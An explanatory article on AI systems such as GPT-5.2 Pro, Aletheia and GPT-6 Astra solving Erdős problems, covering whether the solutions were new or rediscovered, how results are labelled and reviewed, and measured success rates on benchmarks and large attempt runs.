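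This family answers #397 because it contains infinitely many equalities with distinct indices. It was in print more than twelve years before Somani's solution. It gives 9,523 equalities with all indices below a million, while Somani's identity gives 352.

The sums are equal because the authors found the family by dividing one of their equalities by another. They chose two equalities that have three coefficients on each side and contain the same pair of neighbouring indices. For j = 1, the first has 68, 101 and 202 on the left and 67, 102 and 203 on the right. The second has 58, 80 and 202 on the left and 57, 81 and 203 on the right. In terms of the original coefficients, the right side is four times the left in both. The division removes the indices 202 and 203 and cancels the two factors of 4.

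Neither Google DeepMind's page nor the January copy of Bloom's page cites the paper, and the paper doesn't cite Erdős's 1964 question. The paper addresses Alzer and Fuglede's problem about μ, in which the sums of the indices play no role. The link between the paper and #397 therefore depends on the calculation above, which anyone can repeat in a few minutes, and not on a published comparison.

Somani's identity still isn't in the paper. It has only three coefficients on each side, and the index sums are equal, whereas the paper's families with three always have sums that differ by 1. Three is the smallest number possible for this kind of equality when both sides have equally many coefficients, because Bang and Fuglede proved in 1990 that two products of two normalised coefficients are equal only in the trivial case. The identity is therefore a new solution to Alzer and Fuglede's problem as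 far as this paper goes, even though the answer to #397 wasn't new.

### Recombination or rediscovery

According to Scientific American, many AI solutions to Erdős problems have turned out to be less original than they first seemed. When an earlier proof is found, some people suspect the model's training data contained the proof or its main parts, which the model then reassembled. Others think the model can reach a known result independently, as mathematicians often do.

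The first explanation is hard to test from outside the AI laboratories. In November 2025, after Aristotle's proof of a version of #124, TongKe Xue asked in the Lean community's chat whether one could measure how far a proof is from the closest examples in the training data. The laboratories keep their training data private, so an outsider can compare a proof only with papers that someone happens to find.

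Problem #281, which Somani also solved with GPT-5.2 Pro, supports the second explanation. KoishiChan found that a theorem by Rogers reduces the problem to a result Davenport and Erdős published in 1936. A comment quoted on the discussion site Hacker News says that Rogers's theorem is rarely cited and apparently not available online, which could explain why AI tools didn't know it. The model used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Another comment quoted on Hacker News calls the new proof "still rather different from the literature proof". If the model had copied the old solution, one would expect the two proofs to be more alike.

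The proofs of #728 and #729 are more naturally described as recombination. The AI proof has the same division at 2k and the same two rare events as Pomerance's 2015 paper, which is freely available online. GPT-5.2 Pro may well have learned the method there or from work that uses it. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because almost anyone using Kummer's theorem would look at the digits of m, and the rest of the plan follows naturally from there. Pomerance's own extension combined his old method with one lemma, and it is no less a proof for that. The AI systems still had to notice that the method applied and make the estimates work.

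The 2013 paper is an unlikely source for the #397 proof. A model that had copied the paper's family of solutions would probably have returned four coefficients on each side, with indices growing in proportion to j. Somani's identity has three on each side, and its largest index grows like the square of a. Aletheia found the same identity, which could mean that both models drew on an existing source. But two systems could easily have found it separately, because the search for r(x)·r(x+1) = r(u)·r(v) leads to it after a few small cases.

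## How the results were recorded, and how often such attempts succeed

The pages for #729 and #397 on Bloom's site give the answers and the credit, and the comment thread attached to each page contains the attempts and objections behind the answer. A wiki that Terence Tao started to track AI contributions to Erdős problems also covers both.

### What the labels mean

Each problem page has a status label. A question with a Lean proof is labeled "proved (Lean)" if the answer is yes, as for #729, and "disproved (Lean)" if the answer is no, as for #397. The label doesn't depend on who found the proof, how hard it was, or whether somebody had already proved the same thing.

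According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom explained that the "open" label on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". In October 2025, OpenAI drew attention to ten "open" problems for which GPT-5 had found solutions, but all ten solutions were already in the literature. Bloom called the company's claim a "dramatic misrepresentation". He started the site for his own use, so it's not surprising that its labels are a poor measure of AI's success.

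Participants in the threads informally referee the proofs. Those in the #728 thread decided that Barreto's first Lean proof was only a partial result, and readers of the #397 thread added further families of solutions. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts six cases of a problem losing its resolved status between September 2025 and October 2026. Another five problems had a Lean solution on record in October but still counted as unresolved, because contributors can enter a Lean file before anyone has reviewed it.

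### New solutions and rediscoveries

The wiki lists AI solutions with no known earlier human solution separately from those with one. In practice, entries move only from the first group to the second, because a literature search can find an old proof but can't show that none exists. The first group therefore tends to shrink as people keep looking.

In January, people announced Somani's answer to #397 as the solution of an open problem. By the end of the month, Feng and colleagues had found that #397 is nearly identical to a problem from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They therefore classified #397 as an "independent rediscovery" and #729 as an "autonomous resolution", their heading for new solutions. Their classification draws much the same distinction as the wiki. The 14 January copy of Bloom's page, *Problem #397*,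 doesn't mention the Chinese test.

The olympiad problem also makes it more plausible that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aletheia, which found the same identity, drew on a common source. Contest problems circulate widely online, so a model may have seen a solution in training. Feng and colleagues read the log of Aletheia's reasoning, but not GPT-5.2 Pro's, and saw no sign that Aletheia had copied a published solution directly. They can't rule out that it had absorbed one indirectly, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

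Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, stresses in their paper that even the "new" proof of #729 closely follows earlier human work, particularly Pomerance's. The team describes its classification as an upper bound on novelty. For every AI solution without a known precedent, they find it "highly plausible" that somebody had the result years ago and didn't think it worth publishing, or proved a more general theorem that implies it.

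Tao warns readers on the wiki about this and other ways to misread a success. The Decoder quotes him as saying that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones never received serious attention, so a problem that stayed open for fifty years may not have had much work done on it. The olympiad problem gives a rough idea of how hard #397 is. It was hard enough to help select an exceptionally strong national team, but the examiners expected some students to solve it during the exam.

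Tao also warns that people rarely publish failures, so a list of successes can't show how often AI succeeds. Nobody knows how many people gave #729 or #397 to a model in the months before January and got nothing useful back.

### Problem #281

About a week after #397, Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281. Tao called this solution perhaps the clearest case so far of AI solving an open problem, before KoishiChan found that two old theorems settle the problem.

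Given an infinite list of whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, we choose a remainder for each. We cross out every whole number that leaves the chosen remainder when divided by n₁, then do the same for n₂, and so on. Suppose that, whatever remainders we choose, the numbers left have density 0, meaning that their share of the numbers up to x tends to 0 as x grows. Erdős asked whether, for every ε > 0, there is a single k such that, for every choice of remainders, the numbers left after the first k steps have density below ε.

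There are infinitely many ways to choose the remainders, and a k that works for one choice might fail for another. Rogers's theorem removes this difficulty by showing that, for a finite list of divisors, the most numbers survive when all the remainders are 0. With the divisors 2 and 4, for example, crossing out the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4 leaves the odd numbers, which are half of all numbers. Crossing out the multiples of 2 and the numbers with remainder 1 on division by 4 instead leaves only a quarter. Remainders of 0 leave the most numbers because the crossed-out sets then overlap as much as possible.

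It is therefore enough to find a k that works when all the remainders are 0. By the 1936 theorem of Davenport and Erdős, if the multiples of all the n_i together have density 1, the density of the multiples of n₁, …, n_k tends to 1 as k grows. So for some k, the integers that are not multiples of any of n₁, …, n_k have density less than ε, and by Rogers's theorem the same k works for every other choice of remainders.

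This affects only whether the result was new, not whether GPT-5.2 Pro's proof is correct. The text of the paper by Feng and colleagues, from the end of January, names #281, #333 and #1026 as results that people first announced as new and then found to be redundant, but the paper's table of autonomous solutions still includes #281 as though no precedent were known.

### Tao's tradeoff, and the results that came later

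In a January 2026 post, Tao wrote that in the results so far, the more of a solution came from AI, the less difficult or novel it tended to be.

The solutions that AI produced entirely by itself were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and in many cases somebody then found a very similar result in the literature. In slightly more advanced cases, AI modified an existing solution by a person or another AI system, for instance to turn a partial answer into a full one. Moderately complicated new results came from longer collaborations between people and AI. For the hardest problems, people did nearly all the mathematics and used AI to write code, find references or draw pictures.

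Tao's post doesn't classify #729 or #397, but their categories are fairly clear. #397 belongs with the short autonomous solutions because it took one prompt and some school algebra and had a close precedent. #729 fits as a modified solution, unless the model was given only the bare question, in which case it could be grouped with #397. Either way, both are at the end of the range with the most autonomy and the least novelty.

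Tao presented the tradeoff as an observation about the cases then available, and it soon stopped holding. One exception was Price's single-prompt proof of #1196 in April. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. Nature reports that people who had tried the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability. The model didn't, but according to Tao its solution implicitly established a link between whole numbers and probability. The mathematician Daniel Litt found the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions of the previous months.

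The unit distance problem, #90 on Bloom's list, was a much bigger step. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangement of points comes from algebraic number theory. A group of mathematicians, including Bloom, reviewed it in a companion paper. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that the disproof came up while it was evaluating an unreleased model, rather than in a special project on the problem.

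Bloom writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and had solutions that were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. That is a fair description of #729 and #397. He makes an exception for #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers, and calls their solution a "watershed moment".

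### How often an attempt succeeds

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, is the closest thing to a full count of GPT-5.2 Pro's attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Most of the attempts in the database come from that model. The Decoder reported in January that one to two percent of the attempts on Erdős problems succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

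In the database, "solved" means only that the model produced a claimed solution. Separate labels record the reviewers' verdicts, including "accepted", "incorrect", "known" for a result already in the literature, and "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording but not the intended question. Anyone can contribute attempts, so the problems attempted aren't a random sample.

Even a success rate of one to two percent can produce a burst of announcements. About 700 problems were open at the time, so a single attempt at each would yield between 7 and 14 solutions. Someone who saw only the solutions could easily conclude that the model usually succeeds.

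In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Aletheia on the 700 open problems. The agent's built-in checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly sorted through these and left 27 for specialists to examine closely.

The team set aside 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. In many of these cases, Aletheia had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions of Bloom's site. That left 13 correct answers to the intended questions, or 1.9 percent of the 700. A Lean check would have caught the 137 wrong answers but not the 50 that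 addressed unintended questions.

Only five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new, and three of those settled just one part of a problem with several parts. The literature already contained solutions to the other eight, including #397. The team spent more effort looking for earlier solutions than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found precedents. They judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

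The 13 don't include #728, #729, #401 or #281. All four were open when Aletheia attempted them in December, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved them within about six weeks. So one failed attempt is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach for AI. The December figure may be slightly too low, because the checker rejected 488 answers that the team didn't grade.

By May 2026, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues had run a similar test with an agent that writes its proofs in Lean (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). The agent proved or disproved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The others were variants, parts of a larger problem, or in one case a question about "density" whose answer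 depends on the kind of density meant.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen for their difficulty

All these rates depend heavily on how many easy problems are in the pool. Epoch AI's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids this by fixing a list of hard problems in advance. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open. He included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

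One of the 68 is #376, Graham's $1,000 question about central binomial coefficients with no factor 3, 5 or 7.

The benchmark is also a response to a complaint by Tao. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that most of the evidence on AI and open problems was not gathered under controlled conditions. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said, and companies and users often don't disclose the cost, the number of attempts or how much a person guided the model. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Most of these concerns also apply to #729 and #397.

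In the benchmark, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works without internet access or human help and must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the problems.

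Two out of 68 is about 3 percent, but the chance of success may have varied from problem to problem. Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. The results, including the benchmark run, were as follows.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
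| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | |

The model solved two of the problems on every attempt and three on some attempts. It failed every attempt at nearly all the rest. The attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run alone.

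The disproof of #1 is the most striking of these results. Suppose you pick n numbers between 1 and N so that no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) do this with N = 2^(n−1), and Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed positive multiple of 2^n. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The best construction people had found reduced N to about 0.22 times 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be smaller than any fixed positive multiple of 2^n.

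Bloom has since reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural, but he and Adamczewski write that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested this proof or the other four. More generally, Physics World reports that the mathematician and writer David Bessis argues people can't always follow a proof that Lean accepts, so mathematicians may learn less from it than from an ordinary one. This worry doesn't apply to the short identity for #397.

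The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability, because a model could find a proof and still score zero if formalising it would exceed the $300 budget. The proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long in ordinary prose. Its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

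On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, including many of the 68 on the list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average computing time at about three hours per result. It adds that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved.

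### Comparing the rates

| Attempts | Problems tried | What counts as a success | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | Correct answer to the intended question | 13 (1.9%) |
| The same run | The same 700 | Apparently new answer, at least to a part | 5 (0.7%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, by May 2026 | 353 formal statements | Lean proof or disproof | 9 (2.5%) |
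| Adamczewski and Bloom, August 2026 | 68 hard conjectures | Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 | 2 (2.9%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems in all of mathematics | Full solution | About 234 (6%) |

The success rate hardly changed between December 2025 and August 2026, but the later successes represent much stronger mathematics because the test was harder. Aletheia's successes came from the whole list of open problems, and the new results among them were minor. GPT-6 Astra's two successes came from problems that Bloom had picked for being difficult and important, and it also had to write the proofs in Lean.

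### The number of resolved problems

The total on Bloom's site, by contrast, includes every problem that people and AI systems have ever solved. According to Willems, the site's database contained 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, and 576 of them were resolved: 336 proved, 139 disproved and 101 solved in some other sense.

In September 2025, 352 of the 992 problems on the list were resolved. Not all of the increase of 224 since then is new mathematics. In 177 cases, a problem already on the list changed to resolved, sometimes because somebody had found an old paper. Another 54 problems had known solutions when they were added, and a few reversals and removals lowered the total slightly. The number of unresolved problems barely changed, from 640 to 645, because Bloom and his contributors kept adding problems.

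In January 2026, the month of the #729 and #397 proofs, 28 problems changed to resolved. It was one of the two busiest months, along with October 2025, when GPT-5's literature searches were in the news. Willems's data don't show how many of these changes involved AI.

The share of resolved problems with a solution in Lean rose from less than 1 percent in September 2025 to 54 percent a year later. It is higher for disproved problems (70 percent) than for proved ones (55 percent), perhaps because a disproof is often an explicit example, which tends to be easier to formalise.

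The October count almost certainly leaves out the proofs in OpenAI's release. Willems found that only one problem, #547, changed status to resolved between 9 September and 17 October, and it did so on 18 September, before the release. Contributors still had to review the new proofs and decide which ones answered the questions on the site.
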